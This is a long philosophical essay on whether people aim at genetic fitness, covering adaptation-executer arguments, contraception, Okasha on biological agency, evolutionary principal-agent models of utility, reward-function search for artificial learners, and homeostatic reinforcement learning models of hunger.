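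Tooby and Cosmides say that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits" rather than trying to bring about what selection tends to bring about. They think people miss this distinction because they confuse two similar processes. Some mechanisms in the mind do seek goals. They represent a state of the world, compare it with the present state and change behaviour to reduce the difference. Natural selection also involves feedback, because designs that lead to more copies of themselves become more common.

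Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from a very early age. As adults, they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to the mechanism behind disgust at incest, which uses a childhood spent together as a cue that two people are siblings. Here it ruled out healthy and available partners. If the young adults had been aiming at fitness, or even at avoiding inbreeding, they could have reminded themselves that they were not related.

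Tooby and Cosmides accept that people plan, imagine the consequences of different actions and compare them with their goals, so "blindly" does not mean inflexibly. But those goals are things like good food and sexual satisfaction, which the anthropologist William Irons called intermediate goals.

They also make the stronger claim that nothing could be an all-purpose fitness maximiser. Any decision rule has to rely on cues, and a cue is useful only where it predicts something. For example, growing up together predicts kinship in a foraging band but predicts its absence in a kibbutz nursery. A device that had to succeed in every possible environment could not rely on any cue, because each cue would predict one outcome in some environments and the opposite in others, so it would have to choose at random. This shows that no creature could maximise its fitness everywhere, but not that no creature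 could aim at fitness. The same reasoning applies to getting rich, and plenty of people aim at that. To find out whether people aim at fitness, we have to look at what they do.

### Sweet taste and contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same argument in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, using the example of a screwdriver. It exists because a designer imagined someone turning screws with it. Its consequence may be a cut hand, if the blade slips. Its meaning depends on the user, who may want it as a chisel or a weapon. The screwdriver itself contains only its shape, so it won't remodel itself to fit a different kind of screw.

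He then applies these distinctions to taste buds. They exist because, over thousands of generations, people who liked sugar ate better and had more children. The body contains only a molecular sensor for sweetness, connected to circuits that make a person want more of what she has just eaten. Nothing in her tongue or brain refers to descendants. Today, these circuits may lead her to eat too much chocolate, gain weight and have fewer children as a result.

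Yudkowsky exaggerates when he adds that nobody who was deliberately maximising their genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. One cookie does almost no harm, and refusing a host's baking may lose them a useful friend. Overeating is also weak evidence about what people want, because ignorance could explain it. A creature that wanted only calories might still choose saccharin if it could not tell saccharin from sugar.

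A shopper who reads the label and buys a diet drink because it has no calories is better evidence. She wants the sweetness but is trying to avoid the calories that sweetness used to lead to. She isn't mistaken about the drink, so more information won't change what she buys.

Contraception is a more direct test because it prevents reproduction itself. Okasha describes two tests that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses to decide whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food should stop when it no longer values the food, and it should be able to learn that pressing no longer produces food. Okasha thinks the requirement to learn what causes what is too strict for other animals, but human adults meet it easily. A couple who have used the pill for ten years know that it prevents pregnancy and still have sex, so they are evidently not having it for the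 sake of children.

Having two children and doing more for each may be a good reproductive strategy for some parents, but it is a weak explanation of small families in general. Tooby and Cosmides point out that prosperous people in industrial countries have far fewer children than they could, and fewer than many poorer families in the same countries. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family, but their neighbours showed no desire to copy them. Tooby and Cosmides remark that a famous actress in a low-cut dress attracts more interest than the Hutterites do. The explanation is even weaker for couples who want no children.

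Human population growth also does not show that people's habits increase their fitness. The population grew from about five million to five billion in the ten thousand years before Tooby and Cosmides wrote, but they attribute most or all of this growth to better food production and medicine. Improvements that large could hide many habits that reduce fitness.

An adaptation may still be responsible for the small families. Tooby and Cosmides see promise in the idea that women judge whether they can afford a child partly by how many relatives live nearby, which would have been a sensible cue among foragers. A well-paid woman who lives far from her family might then feel too poor to have a child. If this is right, selection helps to explain her reluctance, but it would be strange to say that she avoids pregnancy in order to have descendants.

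### Is a chess program only an instruction executor?

A defender of the third premise could say that executing adaptations and maximising fitness are not really alternatives. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, only executed instructions, but it was clearly trying to win, and executing instructions was how it tried. Similarly, executing adaptations might be how people maximise their fitness. On this view people maximise their *expected* fitness. They can fail, as Deep Blue could, but only because the world no longer matches their expectations.

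The objection is right that "how" and "why" explanations don't compete, but the comparison with Deep Blue supports the other side. Deep Blue scored the chess positions its moves might lead to and chose moves by comparing the scores. We can say it was trying to reach good positions because the scores were in the program and determined its moves. IBM presumably also hoped for publicity. Telling the machine that a quick, dramatic defeat would get more coverage would not have changed its moves, because nothing in the program represented coverage.

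In people, the nearest thing to the scores is how much they value food, comfort, sex, status and the welfare of those they love. Their fitness corresponds to IBM's publicity. It helps explain why they value those things, but they don't consult it when they choose.

The point about expectations doesn't save the objection either. The couple on the pill correctly expect to have no children. A defender might say that the relevant expectation belongs to a mechanism that "expects" sex to lead to babies, rather than to the couple. But then he could describe any behaviour, even a teenager's suicide, as an attempt to maximise fitness by giving some mechanism a suitable false expectation. We could then predict nothing about what people will do from the claim that they aim at fitness.

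### When biologists may speak of goals

Biologists nevertheless often talk about what organisms want. They say that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold, or that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha defends this practice. The biologist is describing the function of egg-eating as if it were the bee's goal, and no one has to believe that the bee wants anything. Its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid for that.

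Okasha thinks this is more than a figure of speech because it tells us something about the whole bee. Functions belong to individual traits, but only a whole organism can want something or try to get it. Treating a bee as an agent therefore means assuming that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, enhancing its fitness. Okasha requires this unity of purpose of a biological agent, but not every organism has it. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy all the sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, but every sperm that survives carries that X chromosome. Most of the fly's traits promote its reproduction, while this one promotes the spread of certain genes at the fly's expense, so a biologist who treated the fly as a single agent would fail to understand it.

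Parasites can also make some of an animal's behavior serve the parasite instead of the animal. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there with its jaws, which makes a sheep more likely to eat it. The climb has a function, since the fluke needs to be inside a sheep to complete its life cycle, but that function doesn't serve the ant.

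Wilson, who reviewed Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), doubts that unity of purpose can settle when this way of talking is legitimate. Most species have some conflict among their genes, so complete unity is rare, and if partial unity is acceptable, it is unclear how much is enough. Mitochondrial genes make some flowering plants male-sterile, which Okasha cites as a case where the plant can't be treated as the agent. Wilson replies that a biologist could still say the plant puts up with the sterility, as people put up with conflicts among their own wishes. He is right that the boundary is vague, but the infected ant clearly falls outside it.

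Okasha is more suspicious of treating natural selection itself as an agent. Doing so implies that selection has a goal and reliably gets closer to it, but he finds no general proof that selection maximises fitness. It also implies foresight, which selection lacks. *Biological welfare economics* (Burnham and Phelan, 2023) describes how the dodo's ancestors reached Mauritius, where birds that nested on the ground and spent less time watching for predators left more offspring than warier birds. When Dutch sailors landed, they could walk up to the dodos and kill them. An agent planning for the dodo's future would have preserved its ability to fly. Economists can still use an imaginary designer to predict what an organism will want.

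Some philosophers are warier of all such talk. According to Veit's *Agential thinking*, Peter Godfrey-Smith accuses biologists who use it of "Darwinian paranoia", and Daniel Dennett replies that Godfrey-Smith gives neither good examples nor much of an argument. The kind of talk that Okasha defends is fairly safe from the charge, because treating an organism as if it were an agent leaves open whether it really is one, according to a summary of his later paper *Concepts of agency in biology*.

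Okasha's defence is therefore not enough to support the argument made by the man's friend. If "aiming at" only means that we can usefully describe him as if he were pursuing fitness, her third premise may be true. But biologists can also describe a cactus as an agent that uses its spines to protect itself from grazing animals, and nobody thinks that a cactus has reasons. For the fourth premise to be plausible, "aiming at" has to mean that he represents leaving descendants as a goal. In that sense, the evidence from contraception counts against the third premise. The friend's argument seems to work only because "aiming at" changes its meaning between the third and fourth premises.

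### From aims to reasons

The fourth premise raises a further question, because people often aim at things that are bad for them. Burnham and Phelan raise it against welfare economics, which evaluates policies by how well people satisfy their own preferences. Economists measure this in money, so if J. P. Morgan would have paid $1,000 for a cigar that cost him a dollar, they count $999 of benefit. Burnham and Phelan object that pleasure and pain evolved as incentives to reproduce, so neither what people enjoy nor what they would pay for it is a reliable guide to what is good for them. People also overestimate how long a new car will please them, and some of their pleasures come from other people's misfortunes.

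Burnham and Phelan's best example is opioids. Heroin and fentanyl produce some of the most intense pleasure people can feel, and addicts will pay almost anything for them. Burnham and Phelan think that if everyone forgot how to make fentanyl, even the addicts would be better off. This is hard to deny, and it shows that wanting something very badly doesn't necessarily give a person much reason to get it.

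Their example of childbirth is less convincing. They quote women who found labour so painful that they wanted to die, and note that parents are on average no happier than other people. They conclude that economics can't explain why women go through with it, whereas evolution can, because we are descended from people who reproduced. But an economist can say that a woman prefers having a child, even with the pain, to having no child, whether or not she expects to be happier. When she asks for an epidural, she is trying to have the child without the pain. Evolution helps explain why women have such preferences, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken.

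Burnham and Phelan don't conclude that people should maximise their fitness. They consider it a fallacy to infer that something is good because it is natural, since smallpox is natural, and they acknowledge that biology offers no replacement for welfare economics. Yet some of their judgements rely on an unstated standard. They list college, flossing and colonoscopies as things that feel bad but are good for fitness. A colonoscopy at sixty has very little effect on fitness, and women who spend longer in education tend to have fewer children. These things are good for a person's health, income and length of life, so the standard seems to be the person's own long-term interests.

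In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich (2004) defends a standard of this kind. He takes from Richard Dawkins the idea that people are vehicles built by genes, and argues that people should put their own goals first. According to Metapsychology's review, he thinks much behaviour comes from fast, automatic systems that evolution built into the brain. By serving the genes, these systems usually serve the person too, but he thinks they serve the genes when the two conflict. A person can override them by reasoning. Prospect's *What drives the human* gives contraception as an example, because people who use it pursue their own goal of pleasure and frustrate the purpose that pleasure evolved to serve.

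Stanovich can also explain what is wrong with the addict's preference. In the example from Philosophy for Life, the addict prefers to take heroin, but on reflection he would prefer not to have that preference. The desire he would keep after reflection is more plausibly what he really wants. This suggests a more defensible version of the fourth premise, in which people have reasons to pursue the aims they would endorse on reflection. Fitness then gives someone a reason only if they would endorse it as an aim, and few people would. Even a woman who longs for grandchildren may love an adopted grandchild as much as a biological one.

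One difficulty for Stanovich is that the desires people endorse on reflection also have causes. He agreed in a 2007 interview that people host memes (ideas that spread from mind to mind) as well as genes, and an idea can spread without being good for anyone who holds it. The addict's wish to be free of heroin may come from his upbringing, and so may another man's conviction that he deserves to suffer. Stanovich can answer that people can still examine their desires, check them against the facts and each other, and give up those that fail, without having to find a desire that has no causes. This method is fallible, but it lets the addict criticise his craving without assuming that a desire must be right because it is natural or because he reached it by reflection.

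The word "rebellion" is more misleading. A couple who use contraception are not disobeying anyone, since their genes have no plans for them. The automatic systems also probably do not serve the genes every time a person's interests conflict with those of their genes. A craving for sugar that makes someone ill and reduces the number of children they have is bad for both the person and the genes. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, this is to be expected because the mechanism never represented the interests of either.

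Low mood shows why an emotion's evolutionary history can't settle what to do about it. Suppose one heritable temperament gives people an average of 2.1 surviving children and another gives them 2.0, but the first also causes eighteen more months of misery over a lifetime. Selection will favour the first, because misery affects selection only through reproduction. A man with that temperament may have low moods that work as they did for his ancestors. They are still bad for him, and the higher average number of children gives him no reason to put up with them, particularly if he doesn't want children.

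The function of low mood could still be useful evidence. If low mood usually makes people stop wasting effort, then a treatment that lifted the man's mood might also make it easier for him to spend his savings on another hopeless café. He and his doctor should consider that, just as someone who takes painkillers for a broken ankle still has to keep weight off it. But the reason to stop would be that the business can't succeed, which he can find out from his accounts. Once he has closed the café and accepted that it won't reopen, staying miserable for another month won't save him any effort.

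## Why selection would give an agent wants other than offspring

Unlike the couple on the pill, a creature that wanted descendants above all else would not use contraception, so it seems selection should have favoured such creatures over us. Several economists have tried to explain why it did not, using a model that other economists built to study firms.

The owner of a firm wants profit, but she knows less about the daily business than her manager does, so she writes a contract that pays him for results she can measure. She hopes that he will make money for her while pursuing his own pay. Economists call her the principal and him the agent. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, credits Kenneth Binmore with the idea of nature as the principal and the individual as the agent. The individual's utility function replaces the contract, and offspring replace profit. The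 question is then which utility function would produce the most offspring.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain why selection would leave the agent any choice. If conditions had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have built an automaton with the right response to each of them. But an individual can see that the fruit on the far bank is ripe this week, which is a fact selection can't have acted on.

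### Choosing between unfamiliar gambles

Suppose a forager discovers two new hunting grounds. The amount of food she gets on each visit depends on luck, and she doesn't know the odds at either. This is a *two-armed bandit* problem, named after a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. Her ancestors never saw these hunting grounds, so she can't have inherited a preference for one of them, but she could have inherited how satisfying she finds a given amount of food.

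*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) shows that this is enough. The forager can follow a rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities: she visits the two grounds alternately, adds up the satisfaction from each, and settles on the one with the higher total once the gap reaches a set size.

The rule only works if her satisfaction increases with food in the right way. Suppose her rate of producing offspring rises with the square root of her food, so that 4 units give a rate of 2, 9 units give 3, and no food gives 0. The safe ground always yields 4 units, while the risky ground yields 9 units half the time and nothing the other half. The risky ground provides more food on average, 4.5 units against 4, but fewer offspring, 1.5 against 2. If her satisfaction is proportional to food, she will probably settle on the risky ground. If 9 units satisfy her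 only one and a half times as much as 4 do, she will tend to settle on the safe one, where she produces more offspring. Robson proves that when there are many repetitions, the simple rule is optimal whatever the odds, provided the utility function is based on the rate of producing offspring.

Robson also proves a converse, that any rule which is optimal for every possible set of odds must have this same utility function implicit in it. This is true only in a revealed-preference sense. An observer could work out the square-root function from the forager's choices, but nothing inside her need correspond to it. So Robson has shown that an internal measure of satisfaction would be sufficient for success, and that a successful creature must choose as if it had one, but not that it must actually have one.

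In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher Jack Vromen doubts even the first half. Keeping a running total over many visits takes a good memory, he points out, particularly for an animal with other things to attend to. He suggests that our ancestors more likely stayed with whatever had just satisfied them and switched whenever it disappointed them. A creature following this cruder rule might switch back and forth forever, even with the right utility function. Vromen concludes that Robson, who takes the utility function for granted, has really explained why it helps to be clever.

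Vromen is right that the utility function isn't enough by itself, but he may underestimate what small brains can do. Robson's survey describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two feeding options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which option was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest possible payoff. They evidently used more than their latest experience, though the experiment doesn't show that they kept a running total.

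There is also some direct evidence of a utility-like quantity in the brain. Robson and Robalino describe a 2014 study in which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz offered two monkeys gambles for juice. They worked out each monkey's utility function by finding the guaranteed amount of juice it treated as equal to each gamble. This function measured how much the monkey valued juice, not descendants. The experimenters then gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded the neurons that release dopamine. The firing rates rose with the amount of juice in roughly the same pattern as the utilities. Robson and Robalino take this as evidence that utility is "substantive", meaning that it exists as neural activity that drives choice. The match alone can't show that the activity drives choice, and Robson and Robalino acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether dopamine mainly serves learning or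 wanting.

### Why want food?

In Robson's bandit problem, the forager values food only as far as it leads to offspring, so she could want offspring and treat food only as a means to them. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) argue that selection would still give her a liking for food itself, because neither selection nor the individual has all the relevant information. Over many generations, people who liked food left more descendants, so a liking for food carries information about its effect on reproduction. Rayo and Robson mean only this history when they say that nature "knows" something. The individual, in turn, knows where the food is.

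A choice between two actions shows how the information combines. A woman can rest, or she can walk to a ridge where there may be nuts. If one point stands for a thousandth of an expected child, the walk subtracts 10 points through energy use and risk, and finding nuts adds 30.

Suppose first that she wants only children. She can judge whether there are nuts on the ridge, but she has little idea whether eating them will help her have children, and she puts the chance at one in four. Even when she can see the nuts, the walk seems to be worth

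1/4 × 30 − 10 = −2.5,

so she rests, and misses a gain of 20 points.

Her sister likes nuts. Eating them gives her 30 units of pleasure, and the walk causes her 10 units of discomfort, so she goes whenever she thinks the chance of finding nuts is better than one in three. When she can see them, she goes and gains the 20 points. Late in the season, when the chance is one in five, the walk is worth 6 − 10 = −4, so she stays at home. An automaton that always walked to the ridge would lose those 4 points. Although the sister never thinks about children, she does better than both the automaton and the woman who wants only children.

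Rayo and Robson prove more generally that, under their assumptions, a utility function consisting of offspring alone is almost never the best one for an agent who lacks the information that selection has accumulated. They also show that adding a separate term for the action itself can produce a function that leads to the best choice. The theorem allows for a desire for children, but it implies that people should have other basic desires as well, and that they will sometimes give up what looks to them like a chance of more offspring to satisfy those other desires.

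Selection could instead have given the woman an inborn belief that nuts lead to children. She could then want nothing but children and still walk to the ridge. Rayo and Robson accept that this would work equally well in their model, but find it unrealistic. Nobody is born knowing that a partner with a compatible immune system is likely to have healthier children, but people with compatible immune systems do seem to smell good to each other.

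A shopper's choice of a diet drink is another reason to think that selection worked through desires. If all she wanted was children, and she had an inborn belief that sweet things would help her have them, reading on the label that the drink has almost no calories would put her off. She chooses it anyway, which suggests that she wants sweetness for its own sake.

### Why not learn from the children you have?

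The woman who wants nothing except children could try to learn what helps her have them, but she will have very few children to learn from. For example, she could eat nuts for a few years, then go without, and compare how many children she had in each period.

Robson and Robalino illustrate this with two options. Option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B gives two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An individual who doesn't know this tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and tosses a coin if they gave the same number. A wins outright with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9. She therefore commits to A with probability

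4/9 + 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/3,

and makes the wrong choice a third of the time.

An individual born with a liking for A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average. An individual who experiments has an average of 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9, if we ignore the offspring from the trials. The difference of about 7 per cent compounds over generations. If both types reproduce asexually and start in equal numbers, the type with the inborn liking will be about twice as common after ten generations.

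More trials would make mistakes rarer, but few people have enough children to run them. Food gives much quicker feedback, since a forager may eat a thousand meals for every child she has. Robson compares a liking for food to the scores that Deep Blue gave to chess positions. A programmer could set the value of a rook by analysing many complete games, and the machine could then use that value without seeing the games. Similarly, a liking for food lets one person benefit from the experience of many ancestors.

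This also explains why the liking can outlast its usefulness. A person's desires encode information about her ancestors' world, and she can't update that information by reading. Rayo and Robson note that their mechanism may no longer be the best one for reproduction now that people have contraception.

### How strong a want should be

Inherited desires can also mislead someone who has good information of her own. Rayo and Robson find that how far these desires should override her own information depends on how reliable each source is.

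Suppose a woman has to decide how far to keep from an unfamiliar animal. If she goes too close it may attack her, and if she stays too far away she loses a chance to gather food. The cost rises with the square of the difference between her distance and the best one. Ancestral experience points to 100 metres, while what she can see of the animal suggests 20. If the two are equally reliable, the best choice is the average, 60 metres. If ancestral experience is four times as reliable, it should get four times the weight:

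(4 × 100 + 1 × 20) / 5 = 84 metres.

If she cared only about offspring and relied on what she could see, she would stop at 20 metres. Selection can move her to 84 metres by adding a dislike of being anywhere other than 100 metres away, weighted four times as heavily as offspring. If her information were perfect, the best weight for this dislike would be zero.

Rayo and Robson use this to explain why a hiker crossing Baffin Island worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although they say rivers are the greater danger overall because the hiker has to cross so many. There is rarely a good reason to approach a large carnivore. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, though, and whether to cross a particular one depends on conditions they can see. On Rayo and Robson's account, selection therefore favoured a strong fear of bears but mostly left people to judge for themselves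 whether to cross a river.

This is only an anecdote, and someone could just as easily say that bears are frightening because they chase people. Better evidence is that monkeys with no inborn fear of snakes quickly learn to fear them by watching a frightened monkey, but are much harder to teach to fear flowers the same way. Rayo and Robson extend their model to an individual who can watch what another does, and find that she should be more easily influenced where ancestral information is more precise. This result fits the evidence from monkeys, although psychologists had observed the pattern long before the model existed.

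### Rewards for artificial learners

These models assume that selection finds the best utility function. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto instead searched for it by computer. They built a small grid world with two boxes that could contain food, and a simple program that learned by trial and error which actions brought reward. They defined fitness as the amount of food the learner ate over its lifetime. They then gave each of a large set of reward functions to new learners and measured how much those learners ate.

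In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first half of a learner's life. The obvious reward function is the fitness measure itself, which gives points only for eating. A learner with this reward function had nothing to learn from until the food appeared. The best reward functions also gave points for opening boxes. Learners with these rewards spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer might have called play, and so they already had the skill when it became useful.

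In another experiment, fitness depended only on how much of the time the learner was not hungry, but the learner could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward function rewarded the learner for relieving thirst as well as hunger.

The fitness measure did worse because the learners were limited. A learner that knew in advance how the boxes worked, or could plan perfectly, would have gained nothing from a reward for opening them. Rayo and Robson explain the liking for food in the same way, but here the experimenters did not have to assume that the designer knew anything. They kept whichever reward functions led to the most eating, which is closer to what natural selection does. Because they chose the world and the candidate rewards, the experiments show that selection could favour such wants, but not how often it has.

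### Expecting to be happier in California

More troublingly, desires might also differ from fitness by giving people false expectations of how happy they will be. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles reported similar satisfaction with their lives, but the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be considerably happier. Psychologists call the satisfaction that guides a choice *decision utility* and the satisfaction that follows it *experienced utility*. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that selection would favour a gap between the two.

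Robson and Samuelson assume that the brain limits how good or bad anything can feel, and that people can't reliably tell two options apart when the difference in feeling is very small. Rayo and Becker had used the same assumptions in a model of happiness. Robson and Samuelson add a second choice that depends on how the first turned out.

In a simplified example, a woman chooses between a poor valley, worth about 20 units of fitness, and a rich one, worth about 80. She then chooses between two camps in her valley, one of them 4 units better than the other. Her feelings run from 0 to 10, and she can't reliably notice a difference of less than half a point. If that scale covers 0 to 100 units of fitness, the valleys feel like 2 and 8, and she easily picks the rich one. But the camps in the rich valley, worth 78 and 82, feel like 7.8 and 8.2, so she may well pick the wrong one.

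Now suppose her feelings adjust after she arrives, so that the scale runs from 70 to 90 units. The camps now feel like 4 and 6, so she can tell them apart. In the poor valley, her scale would have run from 10 to 30, and the camps there, worth 18 and 22, would also have felt like 4 and 6.

The adjustment helps her choose a camp, but if she knew about it, it could lead her to choose the wrong valley. Her happiness in the better camp will be 6 in either valley. If she foresaw this and cared only about her happiness, she would have no reason to prefer the rich valley, and might lose 60 units of fitness by choosing the poor one. Selection therefore favours people who expect the rich valley to feel like 8 and then find that it feels like 6. Robson and Samuelson say that evolution "systematically misleads the agent".

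In their own model the adjustment is more extreme but works in the same way. They also consider a simpler design in which the feelings behind the first choice depend only on its immediate results. This design misleads nobody, but it fails when the first choice is an investment, such as learning a skill, because the person has to weigh immediate results against later benefits. The illusion should also apply to bad outcomes, so someone who dreads moving to a poor valley should find, on average, that it is less bad than she expected.

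Schkade and Kahneman suggest that people who move to California to be happier may be making a mistake. Robson and Robalino reply that the choice is still the best one, because decision utility is the right basis for deciding whether to move and experienced utility for decisions after the move. But this is true only if "best" means best for fitness. If someone moves to be happier and won't be, she has made a mistake by her own standard, however many children she has. Robson and Robalino's model explains why such mistakes might be common, but it doesn't show that they aren't mistakes.

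The evidence from California is also too weak to support the model. The Michigan students may have overestimated the effect of the weather simply because the question made them think about it. To support the evolutionary account, researchers would have to show that feelings readjust in the way that best helps people make their next decision.

### One utility function or many mechanisms?

Most of Robson's argument compares a creature that has fixed responses with one that has a utility function and chooses flexibly. In his survey, he also argues for the second kind on the grounds that its brain would need less wiring. Suppose there are 20 possible meals. Selection would have to encode 190 comparisons to build in the better choice from every pair. It could instead encode a utility for each meal, which would take only 20 numbers plus some general ability to compare them.

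Vromen finds this arbitrary. He sees no reason why fixed responses should take the form of pairwise comparisons, and he complains that Robson confuses what it takes to evolve a brain with what it takes to run one. A creature that works out the best option afresh each time must repeat that effort and can make errors. Vromen also argues that Robson leaves out the most likely alternative, a set of specialised mechanisms of the kind that Tooby and Cosmides propose. Such mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour because each responds to particular cues and can follow rules of the form "if A, do this; if B, do that". They can also create new desires, so a person need not reason from a fixed list of them.

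The design that selection would favour depends partly on how often our ancestors faced new problems. Specialised mechanisms would have used fewer resources and been more reliable if most problems recurred, but a general ability to compare options would have been worth the extra resources if many were new. Vromen objects, with some justification, that Robson offers no evidence that our ancestors faced problems like the two-armed bandit, or that they ever competed with simple automata.

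The evidence on siblings supports Vromen in at least one area, because a cue changes people's desires whatever they know about their relatedness, and this is hard to describe as flexible reasoning from a fixed set of desires. But when a person's mechanisms would lead to different actions, something still has to determine which action the person takes.

Rayo and Robson's main argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. It requires selection to have stored information in what people want, and a specialised mechanism can store it equally well as a utility function. A person could have dozens of separate desires that each tended to help her ancestors reproduce, without one consistent function that combines them.

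### Where fitness and utility come apart

Some writers go further than Robson and treat fitness in biology and utility in economics as nearly the same quantity. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, separates two claims in this idea: that fitness and utility often rank options in the same order, and that they play the same role in their respective theories.

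Schulz finds the claim about rankings plausible in many cases, since creatures that prefer what is good for their fitness will tend to spread. He allows for exceptions, especially in a species like ours, where people may come to prefer whatever is popular or entertaining. He has more serious doubts about the claim that they play the same role.

His main argument compares prairie dogs with car owners. Prairie dogs that live with extreme changes in temperature could evolve greater resistance to them, but instead they dig tunnels where the temperature is steadier. Biologists can compare the fitness of a prairie dog with and without tunnels, because both figures measure expected reproductive success. The car owner is a woman who would like a new car but can't bear to spend her savings, and who solves the problem by coming to prefer her old one. We can't say that she has raised her utility as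 the prairie dogs raised their fitness, because a utility function represents only one set of preferences, and its zero point and unit are arbitrary. If her old car had a utility of 3 before she changed her mind and has 7 now, we can't conclude that she is better off, because the numbers come from different scales.

This is a good reason not to equate fitness with utility, but it is mostly compatible with the models of selection as a principal, which use fitness to compare creatures with different desires and utility only to describe how each creature chooses. It is a bigger problem for Robson and Samuelson, because they compare how happy a person expects to be with how happy she becomes after her utility function has changed. This works only because they treat utility as a physical quantity in the brain with a fixed maximum and minimum. Schulz accepts that such a quantity could make the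 comparison meaningful. Without it, there would be no basis for saying that the woman in the rich valley had been misled.

Schulz also points out that an ideally rational chooser compares all the available options and picks the best, while selection improves existing designs in small steps. If a better set of desires required two changes, each harmful without the other, selection might never reach it. Proving that some utility function would be best for fitness therefore doesn't prove that any creature has it.

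### A principal that does not exist

The economists who use the model describe the principal as a metaphor. Robson and Samuelson say that they do not believe evolution "literally or deliberately solves a maximization problem". They imagine a population whose members inherit different utility functions, where the fitness of each function doesn't depend on how common the others are. If mutation produces enough variety, the function with the highest expected fitness will eventually take over, so treating evolution as a designer gives the right answer.

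These conditions are more plausible for some desires than for others. How much a liking for nuts helps one person may not depend much on how many other people like nuts. But how hard it is worth competing for status depends on how hard everyone else is competing. For desires like this, the designer is a less reliable guide to what selection would produce.

Vromen sees another risk in the metaphor. When Robson writes that nature "dictates" a behaviour, he sometimes means that creatures that behave this way leave more descendants, and sometimes that genes fix the behaviour directly. Robson's argument depends on the difference, because his most successful creatures are those whose genes leave them free to choose.

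The metaphor is most misleading about what happens when the contract stops working. An owner would rewrite the contract of a manager who met all his targets while the firm made no money, but nobody can revise people's desires in response to the pill. If people who strongly want children for their own sake now have more of them, and if that desire is partly heritable, it may become more common, but only over many generations.

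## Hunger, mood and happiness as computed quantities

Robson proved that a successful forager must choose as if she had a certain utility function, but the proof does not show how her brain makes those choices. Researchers who study hunger, happiness and mood have proposed quantities that a brain might actually compute, and have compared them with what animals do and what people report. None of these quantities refers to descendants. If any of them deserves to be called utility, it is defined over things like water, fruit and money.

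### Hunger and thirst

Clark Hull's theory of motivation, dominant in psychology in the 1940s and 1950s, held that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a drive. Critics pointed out that animals often act before they lack anything, and that food injected into a vein is not rewarding even though it meets the need. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) revived the theory by combining it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Most reinforcement learning models take the rewards as given, but Keramati and Gutkin derive them from the state of the body.

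They describe that state as a list of quantities, such as glucose, water and temperature, each of which has an ideal value called its *set point*. An animal's *drive* is the distance between its present state and the set points, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after.

They measure the distance by raising each deviation to the power *n*, adding the results, and taking the *m*th root. Suppose *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, and an animal is short of 4 units of food and nothing else. Its drive is √(4⁴) = 16. A mouthful that supplies one unit reduces the shortage to 3 and the drive to 9, so the reward is 7. The reward would be only 3 for an animal short of 2 units, and −1 for one that was already full. If the hungry animal also lacked 4 units of water, the mouthful would reduce its drive from √(4⁴ + 4⁴) ≈ 22.6 to √(3⁴ + 4⁴) ≈ 18.4,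 and the reward would be about 4.3 instead of 7.

Animals behave much like this. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier and when the portions are larger. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. In the model, animals also avoid risk. Two units of food for certain are worth 12 to the hungry animal, while an even chance of four units or none is worth 8 on average. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents that gives these results, so the results show that the model can fit the patterns but not that it predicted them.

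Their main theorem concerns animals that *discount* later rewards, meaning that they give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it. For such an animal, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward on the way to the set point is also the behaviour that keeps the total discounted drive as low as possible. Suppose that a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay, and compare two animals that both start with a drive of 16. One eats 2 units of food and then 2 more, so its drive goes from 16 to 4 to 0. It earns rewards of 12 and 4, which are worth

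12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6.

The other animal lets its shortage grow to 5 units before it eats, so its drive goes from 16 to 25 to 0. Its rewards are −9 and 25, which are worth

−9 + 0.9 × 25 = 13.5.

In both cases, the total equals the starting drive minus a tenth of the discounted sum of the later drives (16 − 0.1 × 4 and 16 − 0.1 × 25), so an animal can raise the total only by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, both animals' rewards would total 16, and neither animal would have a reason to avoid getting hungrier first.

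Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount future rewards. The theorem is correct, but discounting is necessary only because the model rewards changes in drive. An animal penalized at every moment in proportion to its drive would avoid getting hungrier without any discounting. So the theorem shows that rewards for changes in drive would keep a body stable, but it is weak evidence about why animals discount.

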